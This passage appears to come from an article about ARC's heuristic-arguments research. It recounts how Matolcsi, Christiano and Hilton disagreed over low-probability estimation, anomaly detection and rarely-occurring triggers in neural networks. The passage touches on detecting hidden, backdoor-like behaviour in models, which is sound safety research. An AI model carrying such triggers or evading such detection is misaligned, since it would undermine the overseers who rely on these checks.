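The estimate dates from before ARC adopted the matching sampling principle and proved its results for random networks. Those results extend the Liverpool end, but they don't resolve Matolcsi's objections about anomaly detection or about triggers that almost never occur, and they don't involve real-world data. When Christiano described the new plans in 2026, Matolcsi thanked him for the update but said it was no longer possible to engage constructively from outside ARC.

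In 2025 Hilton defended the work on narrower grounds, as a personal view. Hilton argued that ARC could aim for a formal theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. Such a theory would probably be useful for something, just as one would expect a complete human-readable account of a network to be. Hilton thought this was the best case for the work, and it didn't depend on either low-probability estimation or anomaly detection working as planned. Of Matolcsi's objections, Hilton thought the most serious were those about false alarms, tiny probabilities lost among larger errors, and empirical regularities.

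Matolcsi agreed that such a theory would be exciting, but argued that it would have to deal with facts learned from data before it could apply to most networks. Matolcsi also thought the research had a decent chance of producing a useful technique along the way, much as interpretability research had produced sparse autoencoders.
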